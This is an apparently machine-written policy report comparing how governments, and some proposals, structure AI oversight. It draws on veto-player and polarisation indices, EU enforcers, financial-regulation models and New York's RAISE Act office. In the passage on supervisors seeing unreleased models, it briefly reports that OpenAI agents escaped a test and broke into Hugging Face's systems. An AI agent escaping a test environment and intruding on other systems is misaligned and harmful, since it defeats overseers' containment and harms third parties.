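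A study of AI bills in US states used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions under which an outcome occurs. States tended to have many bills if they had a Democratic-leaning electorate and a young population, or high income and a Democratic governor. California, New York and four other states had both combinations. States tended to have few bills if voters leaned Republican, if the population was old and relatively poor, or if it was old and the governor was a Republican.

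Bills on governing AI more broadly come closest to addressing who should oversee it. They were common in high-income states that also had either high poverty or a Democratic governor. Denford and colleagues conclude that a state needs both the money to run AI oversight and politicians who want it.

These results can't test the theories about regulators. The study records which party is stronger in a state but doesn't measure polarisation, the distance between the parties. It also counts bills that legislators introduced, while veto players mostly matter later, when a bill needs their agreement. The article also seems to misclassify Virginia once, listing it among states with a Democratic governor when it discusses governance bills and among those with a Republican governor when it discusses transparency. The finding about income is still useful because rich countries can afford specialist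 regulators more easily, so anyone comparing countries without accounting for income could mistake its effect for an effect of politics.

*Exploring National Artificial Intelligence Policy Trajectories Through Democracy*, an undergraduate thesis (McIlvaney, 2025), tested whether a country's level of electoral democracy predicts how many AI policies it has. It found no statistically significant relationship in data on 69 countries. A significant result would not have explained why countries choose ministries or independent regulators either, because a count of policies does not distinguish a law enforced by a minister from one enforced by an independent regulator.

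### Measuring how hard policy is to change

Researchers have two widely used measures of veto players. The political constraints index, by the management scholar Witold Henisz, starts from the number of branches of government that can block a change: the executive and each chamber of the legislature. It then assumes that each branch's preferred policy, and the existing policy, fall at random on a single line, as QoG's *Political Constraint Index (POLCON) Dataset* explains. (QoG is the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg, which redistributes the data.)

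A simplified version shows how the number of branches becomes a score. The branches can agree on a change only if all their preferred policies lie on the same side of the existing one. With n branches there are n + 1 points on the line, and the existing policy is equally likely to be in any position from left to right. Only the two end positions allow a change, so

chance that policy can change = 2/(n + 1)

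constraint = 1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

The constraint is 0 with one branch, 0.33 with two, 0.50 with three and 0.60 with four, so each new veto player adds less than the one before. The published index also accounts for whether the same parties control several branches and how divided each chamber is.

The most commonly used version, index III, runs from 0 to 1. QoG's *Political Constraints Index V* describes a version that adds the courts and regional governments. Henisz used this version to study how a government's ability to make credible commitments affects economic growth. Adding regional governments matters more for federal countries such as Germany and the United States than for Denmark, so the choice of version could change how the countries rank. The choice of release may also matter, because Wharton's *The Political Constraint Index (POLCON) Dataset* offers a 2025 release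 with important changes to how Henisz constructs the data on veto points.

The *Database of Political Institutions* (Cruz, Keefer and colleagues, 2025) counts the checks on a country's executive. A parliamentary democracy gets one point for having a chief executive and another if competitive elections produced that executive. It gets a further point for each coalition party that the government needs for its majority, and an extra one for each coalition party whose economic position is closer to the main opposition's than to that of the prime minister's party. But the prime minister's own party does not count if voters choose between fixed party lists, on the assumption that the prime minister then controls the party.

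A country governed by two parties that need each other scores 4 under open lists, or 5 if the junior partner is closer to the opposition. If the country in the second case then adopts fixed lists, its score drops back to 4, although the same two parties still have to agree before any law can change. The score therefore combines the number of partners with assumptions about party discipline and ideology.

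The current version of the database ends in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. Its last score for Poland is for a government led by the Law and Justice party, which had left office by the time the digital ministry drafted the country's AI law. Using that score to explain the Polish commission would attribute the decision to the politics of an earlier government.

### Measuring polarisation

The V-Dem project asks country experts whether society is polarised into hostile political camps. Experts rate this from 0, if supporters of opposing camps are generally friendly to each other, to 4, if they are generally hostile, according to Our World in Data's *Political polarization score (central estimate)* (2026). A statistical model converts the answers to a continuous scale. V-Dem explains that five or more experts typically rate each country and that the scores describe the situation on 31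 December.

This score measures how people treat each other in families, clubs and workplaces, whereas the theory about political opponents concerns the distance between the policies that parties want. Hostility can grow much faster than policy disagreement. In *Mapping political polarization around the world*, Wilkin cites research from the 2000s that found Republican and Democratic voters' policy views overlapped even where states voted reliably for one party. Yet the share of American voters who would be displeased if their child married a supporter of the other party rose from about 5% in 1960 to over 60% in 2016.

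Poland is the clearest example of a country whose parties may dislike each other intensely without disagreeing much about who should inspect AI systems. In V-Dem's data for 2024, it is the most polarised member of the OECD, but its lower house passed the AI law by 421 votes to 3.

The Database of Political Institutions has a measure of polarisation that is closer to policy distance. It is the largest gap in economic position (left, centre or right) between the chief executive's party and either its main partners or the largest opposition party. But the measure is zero whenever the chief executive's party has a majority in the legislature. Viktor Orbán's party had such a majority, so Hungary under him would score zero, while V-Dem's experts rated the country the third most polarised in the OECD.

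### Polarisation and the form of oversight

篠原 (Shinohara, 2026) ranks the 38 OECD members by V-Dem's political polarisation score for 2024 in *「Political Polarization」スコアでみる先進国の政治分極化*. Brazil and India are not members, but Wilkin reports that experts rate both as more polarised than the United States. Together, these sources show where seven of the eighteen countries stand on polarisation.

| Country | Expert rating of polarisation | Lead enforcement of AI law | Testing of advanced models |
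|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Above the United States | None | None |
| India | Above the United States | None | Network under a ministry |
| Poland | 1st in the OECD | Independent commission with ministry staff | No national body |
| Hungary | 3rd | Ministry unit | No national body |
| United States | 7th | No general law | Attached agency |
| France | 8th | Ministry unit (proposed) | Network under ministries |
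| Japan | 36th | Ministry guidance without penalties | Attached agency |

Türkiye and Slovenia rank second and fourth. That leaves only fifth and sixth place above the United States, so at most two of the other eleven countries are more polarised than it is. South Korea could be one of them, as Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that political tensions were rising there, in a region where polarisation has traditionally been low. Germany and most other EU members do not score high, according to Shinohara, though they have become more polarised since 2014.

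Polarisation doesn't predict where governments put testing bodies, because their placement varies little. India, the United States and France are much more polarised than Japan, yet all four put testing under ministries.

Enforcement arrangements vary more, but the most polarised countries have not chosen the same kind of enforcement body. Poland created an independent commission, Hungary put a minister in charge and France proposed a ministry unit. Brazil, India and the United States have no general AI law. Polarisation may have made one harder to pass there, but the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia do not have one either.

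A rank comparison can use the nine countries where a law or decree has already given a body the lead: Germany, Italy, Spain, Poland, Ireland, Denmark, Hungary, Lithuania and South Korea. Spain is included because a decree created AESIA in 2023, although AESIA's final designation is still a proposal. The published ranks establish only that Poland is the most polarised of the nine and Hungary the second, which allows 15 pairs of countries to be compared. The more polarised country has the more independent enforcer in seven pairs and the less independent one in five, and the enforcers have the same form in three. Without South Korea, the only non-EU country, those counts are six, five and two.

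Exact scores for the other seven countries might change this result, but a better measure of polarisation might change it more. In opinion polls, as Wilkin notes, the United States appears far more polarised than France, while V-Dem's experts rate the two about equally polarised. Wilkin thinks expert ratings are probably less accurate than polls, although experts can cover many more countries and years.

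### An illustrative count of veto players

A simpler count of veto players can replace the out-of-date database scores. Tsebelis (1995) counts a single-party government in a British-style system as one veto player, and a coalition or a presidential system as several.

The next table is an illustrative count of this kind and does not come from a published dataset. It counts the parties in the government that chose the enforcer, treating permanent electoral allies, such as Germany's CDU and CSU or Hungary's Fidesz and KDNP, as one party. For South Korea, it counts the president and the parliament, which the opposition controlled when the AI law passed in December 2024.

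| Veto players | Ministry unit | Attached agency | Independent regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hungary | | |
| 2 | Ireland, South Korea | Germany, Spain | |
| 3 | | Denmark, Italy | Lithuania |
| 4 | | | Poland |

The nine countries make 36 pairs, of which 20 differ in both the number of veto players and the form of enforcer. In all 20, the country with more veto players has the more independent enforcer. If the nine forms were distributed among the countries at random, a pattern this consistent would occur about one time in 70. The pattern also holds among EU members alone, in all 16 pairs that differ in both respects.

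That figure overstates the pattern, because anyone choosing the counting rules now already knows which form each country picked. But the pattern's direction is still informative, because if veto players replaced independence as a source of credibility, Poland and Lithuania should have needed independent enforcers less than Hungary did.

The count better fits the idea that a regulator's independence serves as a credible promise to protect the public. The promise is more credible if no single party can repeal that independence. Hungary's ruling party could have made an AI regulator independent and reversed the decision a month later, so its promise would have persuaded few people. A Polish government would need the agreement of several parties, and probably of the president, to reverse such a decision.

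Coalition politics could also explain independent regulators, but the Polish record gives this idea little support. Each ministry usually belongs to one party, and its coalition partners may not want that party to control AI oversight alone. An independent body would then be a compromise between the governing parties, whether or not it persuades anyone outside the government. In Poland, the digital minister came from the Left and the finance minister from the larger Civic Coalition. Yet the finance ministry suggested a unit inside the digital ministry, which it would hardly have done if the Civic Coalition had wanted to keep AI oversight away from its partner.

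### How easily the pattern changes

Several classifications behind the count are open to dispute. The next table shows how many pairs support the pattern of more independence where there are more veto players, and how many contradict it, after each reclassification.

| Change to the count | Pairs that support the pattern | Pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| Poland's commission counts as an attached agency, because a ministry employs its staff | 16 | 1 |
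| The independents who support Ireland's government count as a third veto player | 17 | 2 |
| France joins the comparison, with a proposed ministry unit and a government of four parties | 20 | 5 |
| The United Kingdom joins, with one governing party and mostly independent regulators | 20 | 6 |
| All four changes | 13 | 16 |

Each of these changes is defensible. France's proposal is less certain than a law, but it shows what a multiparty government wanted. The United Kingdom has no general AI law, though Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers generative AI tools in the online services it regulates. Making all four changes slightly reverses the pattern. Among EU members alone, which excludes South Korea and the United Kingdom, the first three changes leave nine pairs that support the pattern and eight that contradict it.

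A party count also doesn't measure how much the parties disagree, which can differ between coalitions of the same size. Tsebelis argued that policy is harder to change when veto players want different things. Denmark's Social Democrats and Liberals have competed to lead the country for decades, while Italy's three governing parties are all on the right. By this argument, policy should have been harder to change in Denmark, but both countries chose attached agencies.

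Formal rules can overstate how much a veto player does in practice. In the United States, a count of formal veto players would show no change in 2025, because the president, the House and the Senate must still agree to most laws. But *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that V-Dem's measure of how far the legislature constrains the president fell by a third that year.

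### Countries with similar politics and different regulators

Poland and Hungary are the most useful pair for testing the theory about political opponents. Both are very polarised, so a government that feared defeat had reason to put AI oversight beyond its opponents' reach. Hungary's government had the votes to do so, but by early 2025 it planned to put a minister in charge, about a year before an election that could have handed that minister's powers to its opponents. Poland's government, which needed several parties to agree and faced a hostile president, protected the commission's chair until 2031.

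The theory can account for Hungary only if the government felt safe in office, cared little about AI oversight or expected its opponents to repeal any protection. Each is possible, but a theory predicts little if it can explain a ministry, an attached agency or an independent regulator equally well, depending on what we assume ministers privately expected.

Denmark and Lithuania weaken the case that veto players predict the choice. Both had three-party governments and had to follow the same EU law by the same date, but Lithuania chose an independent regulator and Denmark chose an agency attached to a ministry. Their existing institutions may explain the difference, since Lithuania already had a communications regulator with some of the necessary skills and Denmark had an agency for digital government.

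Trust in officials may also matter. Denmark had one of the three highest liberal democracy scores in 2025, according to Nord and colleagues, and Ennser-Jedenastik found no party-linked appointees at its regulators. Where ministers rarely interfere in individual cases, companies and citizens have less reason to demand a law against interference. If this explains Denmark's choice, the choice is weak evidence of how independent its AI oversight will be in practice.

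Germany and Ireland each had two main governing parties. Germany chose an agency as its lead body, with a protected chamber for the most sensitive cases. Ireland gave a minister the job of coordinating 15 existing bodies, several of which ministers cannot instruct. Comparing only the lead bodies therefore makes Irish oversight look less independent than it is. Scoring each task separately would help, but the results would then depend more on how many bodies each country has.

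### Why more countries would not be enough

Eight of the nine countries are EU members that responded to the same law within about three years, and their officials could watch one another decide. If Spain's early agency influenced Italy's choice, the two countries are not independent pieces of evidence. EU members also tend to have coalition governments, so the EU has few single-party governments for comparison.

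Most countries outside the EU have no general AI law, and veto players and polarisation may help to explain why. Comparing only countries that have an enforcer leaves out those where opponents blocked the law that would have created one. The insulation theory predicts such failures in very polarised countries, so excluding them could hide some of the best evidence for it.

The factors that determine a country's number of veto players may also directly affect the form of its regulators. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) point out that Denmark abolished its second chamber, while Germany and Australia kept theirs. If the same political habits led a country to simplify its parliament and to trust its ministries, the number of veto players would predict the form of its regulators without causing it.

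The date of each score also matters. The Henisz index and the Database of Political Institutions describe conditions on 1 January, while V-Dem describes those on 31 December, so V-Dem's score for 2024 and the Henisz index for 2025 refer to almost the same moment. A fair test would use the score closest in date to each government's decision, which means 2023 for Spain and 2026 for Poland. The newest score, even if accurate, would sometimes be the wrong one to use because it could reflect events after the decision. For Hungary, it does not matter that V-Dem's scores for the end of 2025 predate the April 2026 election, because the government had already made its choice.

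### What a stronger test would look for

Each theory predicts a different pattern, and some patterns would count clearly against it.

| Explanation | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A promise to investors | Less independence where there are more veto players, mainly for uses of AI that require costly investment | More independence where there are more veto players, even for those uses |
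| A promise to protect the public | More independence where there are more veto players, mainly where ministers would be tempted not to enforce the rules | No relationship, or less independence |
| Protection from political opponents | More independence where parties disagree about AI and the government fears defeat but can pass a law | Governments in that position repeatedly keep oversight in ministries |

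The illustrative count is some evidence against the investor explanation, and Hungary is some evidence against the one about opponents, but neither is strong enough to reject a theory. With eight EU countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With all 27 members, the threshold would fall to about 0.38. In Gilardi's 2005 study, the European countries with the most and the fewest veto players differed by only about 0.2 on the independence index. An effect of that size could easily go undetected in a sample of eight.

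Measuring the outcome better would help as much as adding more countries. Instead of sorting bodies into three forms, researchers could score each national AI law with the questions that Hanretty and Koop found most informative, such as how long board members serve. Germany's protected chamber and Poland's borrowed staff would then affect the scores, and researchers would not have to decide whether each body as a whole is independent.

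Comparing several bodies within each country would help separate politics from national habits. Most EU governments have now chosen enforcers for both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. A researcher could test whether the gap in independence between the two enforcers is larger in countries with few veto players, where ministers who want control can act alone. This would hold constant a country's legal traditions, wealth and public trust in officials, but it would have to allow for the Digital Services Act's stricter rules on independence.

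Testing the theory about opponents also requires measuring what parties want from AI oversight. Party manifestos, amendments and votes on national AI laws could show this. Opinion polls from the months before each decision could show how likely the government was to lose power.

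## Whether the models of financial regulation transfer to AI

Several recent proposals for AI oversight copy the specialised regulators of banks and stockbrokers. Research on central banks also produced much of the theory about credible promises. Both the regulators and the theory may depend on features of finance that AI lacks. Four models of financial regulation come up most often.

| Model | Who decides | Who pays | Strongest power over a firm |
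|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous supervision | Public examiners assigned to the firm | Often the supervised firms, through fees | Withdrawing its licence |
| Self-regulatory organisation | A private body under a public regulator | Its members | Expelling it from the industry |
| Central bank | A board with long terms and a narrow mandate | The bank, from its own income | Refusing to lend to it |
| Council of regulators | Heads of existing agencies, voting together | Varies | Placing it under a stricter supervisor |

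A country can combine models of financial regulation. The US Federal Reserve, for example, is a central bank that also examines banks continuously and has a seat on a council of regulators.

### Examiners who stay with one firm

Regulation in the narrow sense sets general rules, while supervision is the mostly confidential work of checking how each bank manages its risks. A speech published by the US bank regulator OCC (2024) describes supervisors' roles as ranging from persuasion to coercion. Some examiners work on site at the largest American banks, where they read internal reports, question staff and press managers to correct weaknesses before the bank breaks a rule.

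In *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, Michael Bennett argues that supervision requires wide access to information, constant monitoring and close knowledge of a particular company, but does not require being on the premises. Formal examinations are too rigid and labour-intensive to provide all of this. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) therefore recommends reserving them for the most serious risks, using software to check routine documents, and following a bank's own risk reports and audits between examinations.

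In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills makes the main argument for applying this approach to AI. Under this proposal, a legislature would first prohibit companies from training models above some threshold of computing power unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors would then receive regular reports, ask for more when something worried them and observe internal meetings. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. Governments would build up knowledge this way before writing detailed rules that might soon be out of date.

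Supervisors could also see models that the public cannot. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Keshav Narayan, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, so a regulator that tested models only just before release would not have examined it yet.

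Wills accepts that supervisors may use their discretion arbitrarily, or become too deferential to companies that can pay much higher salaries. Their access to company secrets would also make them a target for hackers. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's. This resembles the bank model, but the evaluators cannot order changes, and a company can withdraw a voluntary promise.

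### An industry body under a public regulator

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run or industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules under a public regulator's supervision. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. Almost every firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to it. FINRA examines its members and can fine or exclude them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and reviews its decisions.

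The idea of a FINRA for AI spread quickly in 2026. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts proposing it in April and seeing Google adopt the structure in June. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, published a detailed version on 14 July. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new body would report to the SEC under that plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

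In Hassabis's version, AI companies would fund the body, but independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. Developers would at first volunteer their models for tests up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation.

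Supporters argue that such a body could move faster than a government department and hire people who understand the technology. An article in Lawfare adds that it would address a collective action problem, since no developer wants to be cautious alone. If developers agreed among themselves to slow down, the agreement might count as a cartel under competition law. Le360 reports that, for this reason, even a body set up by the industry itself would need a law.

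The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes industry funding as one of the plan's main weaknesses. It compares this funding to credit ratings before 2008, when the companies selling securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA's public board members must outnumber those from the industry, but critics still worry that the public members develop conflicts of interest over time. The paper proposes letting companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining what "safe" means.

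FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can offend almost any of them without risking much of its budget. If six developers paid equal shares for an AI body, each would provide 17% of its budget. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected that a small group of AI companies should not set the rules for everyone. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts a limited role for self-regulation but warns against locking in a system that favours the leading companies.

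The regulatory model would not offer much protection from politicians either. Over the decades, the SEC took more and more control over the rules and decisions of the organisations it oversees, as the Cato Institute recounts. The president can probably now dismiss the SEC's members at will. A White House that wanted an AI model approved could therefore press the SEC to put pressure on the new body.

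Giving the body more freedom could create a legal problem, because American courts limit how much government power a private organisation may exercise without public control. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body might also have to wait for government review before barring a developer, and a dangerous release could do damage within days. Critics of FINRA already consider it too powerful. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports the AI proposal but refers to an earlier Examiner article that called such organisations an "administrative state inside the administrative state".

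### Competing private certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Each developer could choose one of these bodies or remain uncertified. A certified developer would have to meet a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue the developer for damages.

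Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that nobody yet knows which oversight methods work best. Competing certifiers could try different methods. They would also examine whole companies rather than single models, because developers update models constantly and a threshold that covers only the most advanced models today will cover ordinary ones in a few years.

One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, and the government would oversee the certifiers. Whether the threat of losing authorisation is enough to deter leniency depends partly on how many clients each certifier has.

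Suppose every client pays the same fee, and a certifier that insists on a costly change has a 30% chance of losing that client. If it ignores the problem, it risks losing its authorisation and therefore all its clients. With ten clients, it does better by being strict if the chance of losing its authorisation exceeds 3%, but with two clients, that chance would have to exceed 15%. There are so few developers of the most advanced models that several competing certifiers might have only one or two clients each. The competition that Ball values would then make each certifier more dependent on the companies it checks.

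Ball's incentive also depends on how often courts hold developers responsible for what their customers do. If courts rarely do, protection from lawsuits is worth little and few developers will opt in. The more often they do, the more valuable the protection is to developers and the more victims give up. A legislature would have to decide whether the certifier's checks prevented enough harm to justify taking away victims' right to sue.

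### A central bank or a council for AI

People in the AI debate usually mention central banks as a standard of independence rather than as a detailed design. The theory behind them is more developed. Levine, Stern and Trillas (2003), in *Independent Utility Regulators*, set out a standard model of monetary policy and applied the same reasoning to regulators of telecommunications and other utilities. In the model, inflation is

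π = bξu + [bξ/(1 + bξ²)]ε

where b is the weight that whoever sets policy gives to employment compared with stable prices, ξ is how strongly employment responds to unexpected inflation, u is the usual shortfall of employment, and ε is a shock to the economy. The first term is inflation that brings no benefit, because people expect it. The second is a useful response to the shock.

With ξ equal to 1, u at 5% and a government that sets b at 1, average inflation is 5% and policy offsets half of each shock. If the government appoints central bankers who care more about inflation, with a b of 0.5, average inflation falls to 2.5%, but they offset only a third of each shock. Bankers who cared only about inflation would eliminate it but offset none of the shocks. The government therefore does best with bankers who care more about inflation than it does, but not only about inflation. The larger the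 shocks, the closer the bankers' priorities should be to the government's.

An AI regulator that cared more about safety than ministers do could make a promise of protection more believable in the same way. But AI produces large surprises, good and bad, and by this reasoning they are a reason not to choose a regulator with a single overriding aim. Levine and colleagues also point to a basic weakness in the model, which assumes that a government unable to keep a promise about inflation can keep a promise not to dismiss its central bankers. This may be why central banks were more independent in countries with many veto players.

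A central bank also has its own income. The Federal Reserve pays its expenses from its earnings, mainly interest on bonds, so it does not need Congress to approve its funding each year. An AI regulator would have no comparable assets, so it would have to charge fees or ask for public money.

The fourth model leaves existing agencies in place and requires them to meet. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 because no single regulator had been responsible for risks to the whole financial system. The council has ten voting members, including the Treasury secretary, who chairs it. It can put a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, agree.

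Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed an international version of this model in their 2023 essay *The AI Power Paradox*. Their "Geotechnology Stability Board" would copy the Financial Stability Board, through which national authorities coordinate financial rules. A national council for AI could similarly bring together the communications, data protection, financial and product safety authorities, and assign a developer outside all their industries to one of those authorities.

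The American council's record is discouraging. It designated AIG, General Electric's finance arm, Prudential and MetLife for stricter supervision. MetLife persuaded a court to cancel its designation, and by late 2018 the council had released the other three. A council costs little and doesn't threaten existing agencies, but a minister who chairs it can leave its strongest power unused.

### New York's AI office

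New York's RAISE Act places an AI office inside the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), reports to the head of the department. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

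The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and send DIGIT summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Developers of any size that train such models must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. DIGIT can write rules and require further reports, and must publish an annual report from 2028.

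DIGIT's powers to punish are much weaker. It can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information, and can collect unpaid fees. For more serious violations, the state's attorney general has to go to court, where the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. DIGIT receives confidential reports under the Act, which is only part of what Wills means by supervision. The Act does not give it power to station examiners in a company, interview the company's staff or stop a release.

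DIGIT's funding follows the financial model more closely. Large developers must pay pro rata shares of the cost of administering the law. If that cost were $12 million a year and six developers paid equally, each would pay $2 million, or 0.4% of revenue for the smallest company covered. But DIGIT still depends on politicians, because New York's constitution requires the legislature to approve the spending.

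DIGIT is the state equivalent of a ministry unit, and the governor can dismiss the head of its department. The attorney general is more independent because voters elect that official separately. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James created a unit in November 2026 to enforce the state's AI laws. A governor who wanted to protect a company could slow DIGIT's work but could not order James to drop a case. An elected attorney general also has political interests, and may favor cases that attract attention over dull but important ones.

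The choice of department fits the view that governments build on what they have. The department's technology and cybersecurity staff were already working on the law when Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee in September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. That employee, Marc Gilman, had been head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Narayan suggests that New York could share confidential AI reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already have.

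A new centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The federal government may challenge the whole arrangement. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to contest state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy, and the White House has criticised a "patchwork" of state rules.

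### What fees, pay and shared staff can do

The Asian financial crisis of the 1990s strongly supported the argument for copying financial regulators. *Regulatory and Supervisory Independence and Financial Stability* (2002), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Marc Quintyn and Michael Taylor, argued that political interference had made several banking crises worse. Before South Korea's 1997 crisis, for example, the finance ministry weakly supervised many lenders other than commercial banks, and risky business moved to the lenders with the weakest supervision.

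Quintyn and Taylor argue that an independent supervisor should be able to write technical rules, apply them to individual firms without interference, protect its leaders from dismissal and control its own budget. They consider freedom from interference in individual cases especially hard to secure, because most supervision happens out of public view and a minister can interfere without anyone noticing. New York gave DIGIT the power to write rules and some control over its budget. Quintyn and Taylor's evidence comes largely from countries that had crises, so it cannot show how often supervision under a ministry prevented one.

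How much fees help with a regulator's budget depends on who controls the spending. The OCC keeps the fees it charges banks. The SEC also collects fees, but Congress decides each year how much it may spend. A separate income is also of little use if the regulator's head does not want to spend it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve to avoid annual votes, but in 2025 an acting director chosen by the president declined to request the next payment. Congress later cut the maximum the bureau could draw.

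Fees also make regulators depend on the companies they oversee, especially where a company can choose its regulator. Before 2008, US savings banks could switch supervisors by changing their type of licence. Washington Mutual provided roughly an eighth of the income of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which treated the bank leniently until the bank failed in September 2008. New York's developers cannot take their fees to another regulator without giving up business in the state, whereas developers under Ball's plan could change certifiers. For AI, a compulsory levy would therefore be safer than a fee that companies pay to an inspector of their choice.

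Higher pay is another advantage that a legislature could copy. Congress exempted the main bank regulators from the ordinary civil service pay scale in 1989 and did the same for the SEC in 2002. Such exemptions narrow the pay gap with private employers but would not close it for AI specialists. Wills expects public bodies to attract people partly by offering them real decisions to make, which is easier for a supervisor that can delay a release than for an office that only receives reports.

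A country with few specialists can also put them in one agency. *Issues in the Unification of Financial Sector Supervision* (2000), by Richard Abrams and Michael Taylor, argues that a single financial supervisor could use scarce staff better, particularly in small countries, and offer them better careers. But it warns that a merger can drive experienced people away, that a body with many aims may neglect some of them, and that governments tend to keep giving a unified agency more tasks. Poland's digital ministry cited the shortage of specialists when it argued for a single AI commission.

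Norway's experience suggests a limit to how far a regulator can pool its staff. It merged its banking and insurance supervisors in 1986 and tried having the same examiners cover both industries, but later went back to specialists. A bank can fail in days if depositors withdraw their money, while an insurer's problems may develop over decades, so examiners look for different things. Testing whether a model can help design a virus and checking whether recruitment software discriminates have even less in common. A single AI authority would probably need separate teams of inspectors, though they could share lawyers, computers and managers.

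### Five conditions that finance meets better

Central banks can be independent partly because outsiders can measure their success. Statisticians publish inflation every month, so a bank that misses its target for long cannot hide it. An AI regulator would be harder to judge. New York's law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and such incidents should be very rare. Suppose the yearly chance of one is 1% under a good regulator and 4% under a poor one. The good regulator would get through five years without a catastrophe 95% of the time and the poor one 82% of the time, so five years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that a regulator was good. Bank supervisors have a similar problem, so the lack of a measurable target weakens the case for modelling an AI regulator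 on a central bank more than the case for modelling it on a bank supervisor.

Bank examiners depend more on the licence. A company may not take deposits without one, so a supervisor can enforce even an informal request by pointing to the risk of losing it. New York's law requires a large developer to file a statement and pay its share, but DIGIT cannot reject a filing on the grounds that a model looks dangerous. Wills's plan would add a licence, though withdrawing it would be harder than closing a bank. When a bank fails, the authorities can usually transfer its accounts to another bank over a weekend, but customers who have built their work around a model may have no close substitute. If the developer has already published the model for anyone to download, no regulator can recall the copies.

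Licensing also determines which firms a bank supervisor must watch. AI regulators have to set their own threshold, usually based on computing power or revenue, and the right threshold changes as the technology improves. A revenue threshold can miss a small company with a powerful model. Foreign developers are even harder to cover. Hassabis wants the American standards to apply to every frontier model, wherever it comes from, but does not explain how the new body would make Chinese developers submit theirs. Finance has a similar problem because risky lending tends to move to firms outside the banking rules, but most of those firms are still under the jurisdiction of the country's courts.

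Bank supervisors also share methods of measuring risk. International rules require a bank to hold capital in proportion to its assets, with riskier assets counting for more, so supervisors in two countries will calculate roughly the same capital ratio for the same bank. In their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy see no equivalent for advanced AI. Models soon reach top scores on existing tests, testers often do not report how uncertain their results are, and a model may change after the test. Without an agreed measure, a developer can dispute any finding, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a supervisor is too strict or too lenient.

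The last condition is that firms want something from the authorities. Central banks lend to sound banks that cannot raise cash elsewhere, and banks accept close supervision partly to keep that protection. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley chose to become bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve, which gave them more secure access to its loans. AI developers do not need a regulator in this way. A government could offer them protection from lawsuits, as Ball suggests, or computing power and public contracts, but the richest developers can do without most of these.

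For now, the American government's main leverage may be the threat of unpredictable intervention. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models, and it had OpenAI change a model before release. Claims Journal reports that both companies thought the measures excessive, and that the FINRA proposal was partly meant to give developers more certainty. Companies may accept a regulator to avoid improvised orders. But promising them a predictable process would give up some of the government's leverage, so it would need to make participation compulsory while companies still fear intervention.

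### When independent supervisors failed

Meeting all five conditions did not prevent failures in finance. Britain's Financial Services Authority was legally independent and funded by industry fees. Yet it admitted in a 2008 internal review that it had not supervised Northern Rock closely enough before the 2007 run on the bank. Parliament later abolished the authority and returned bank supervision to the Bank of England.

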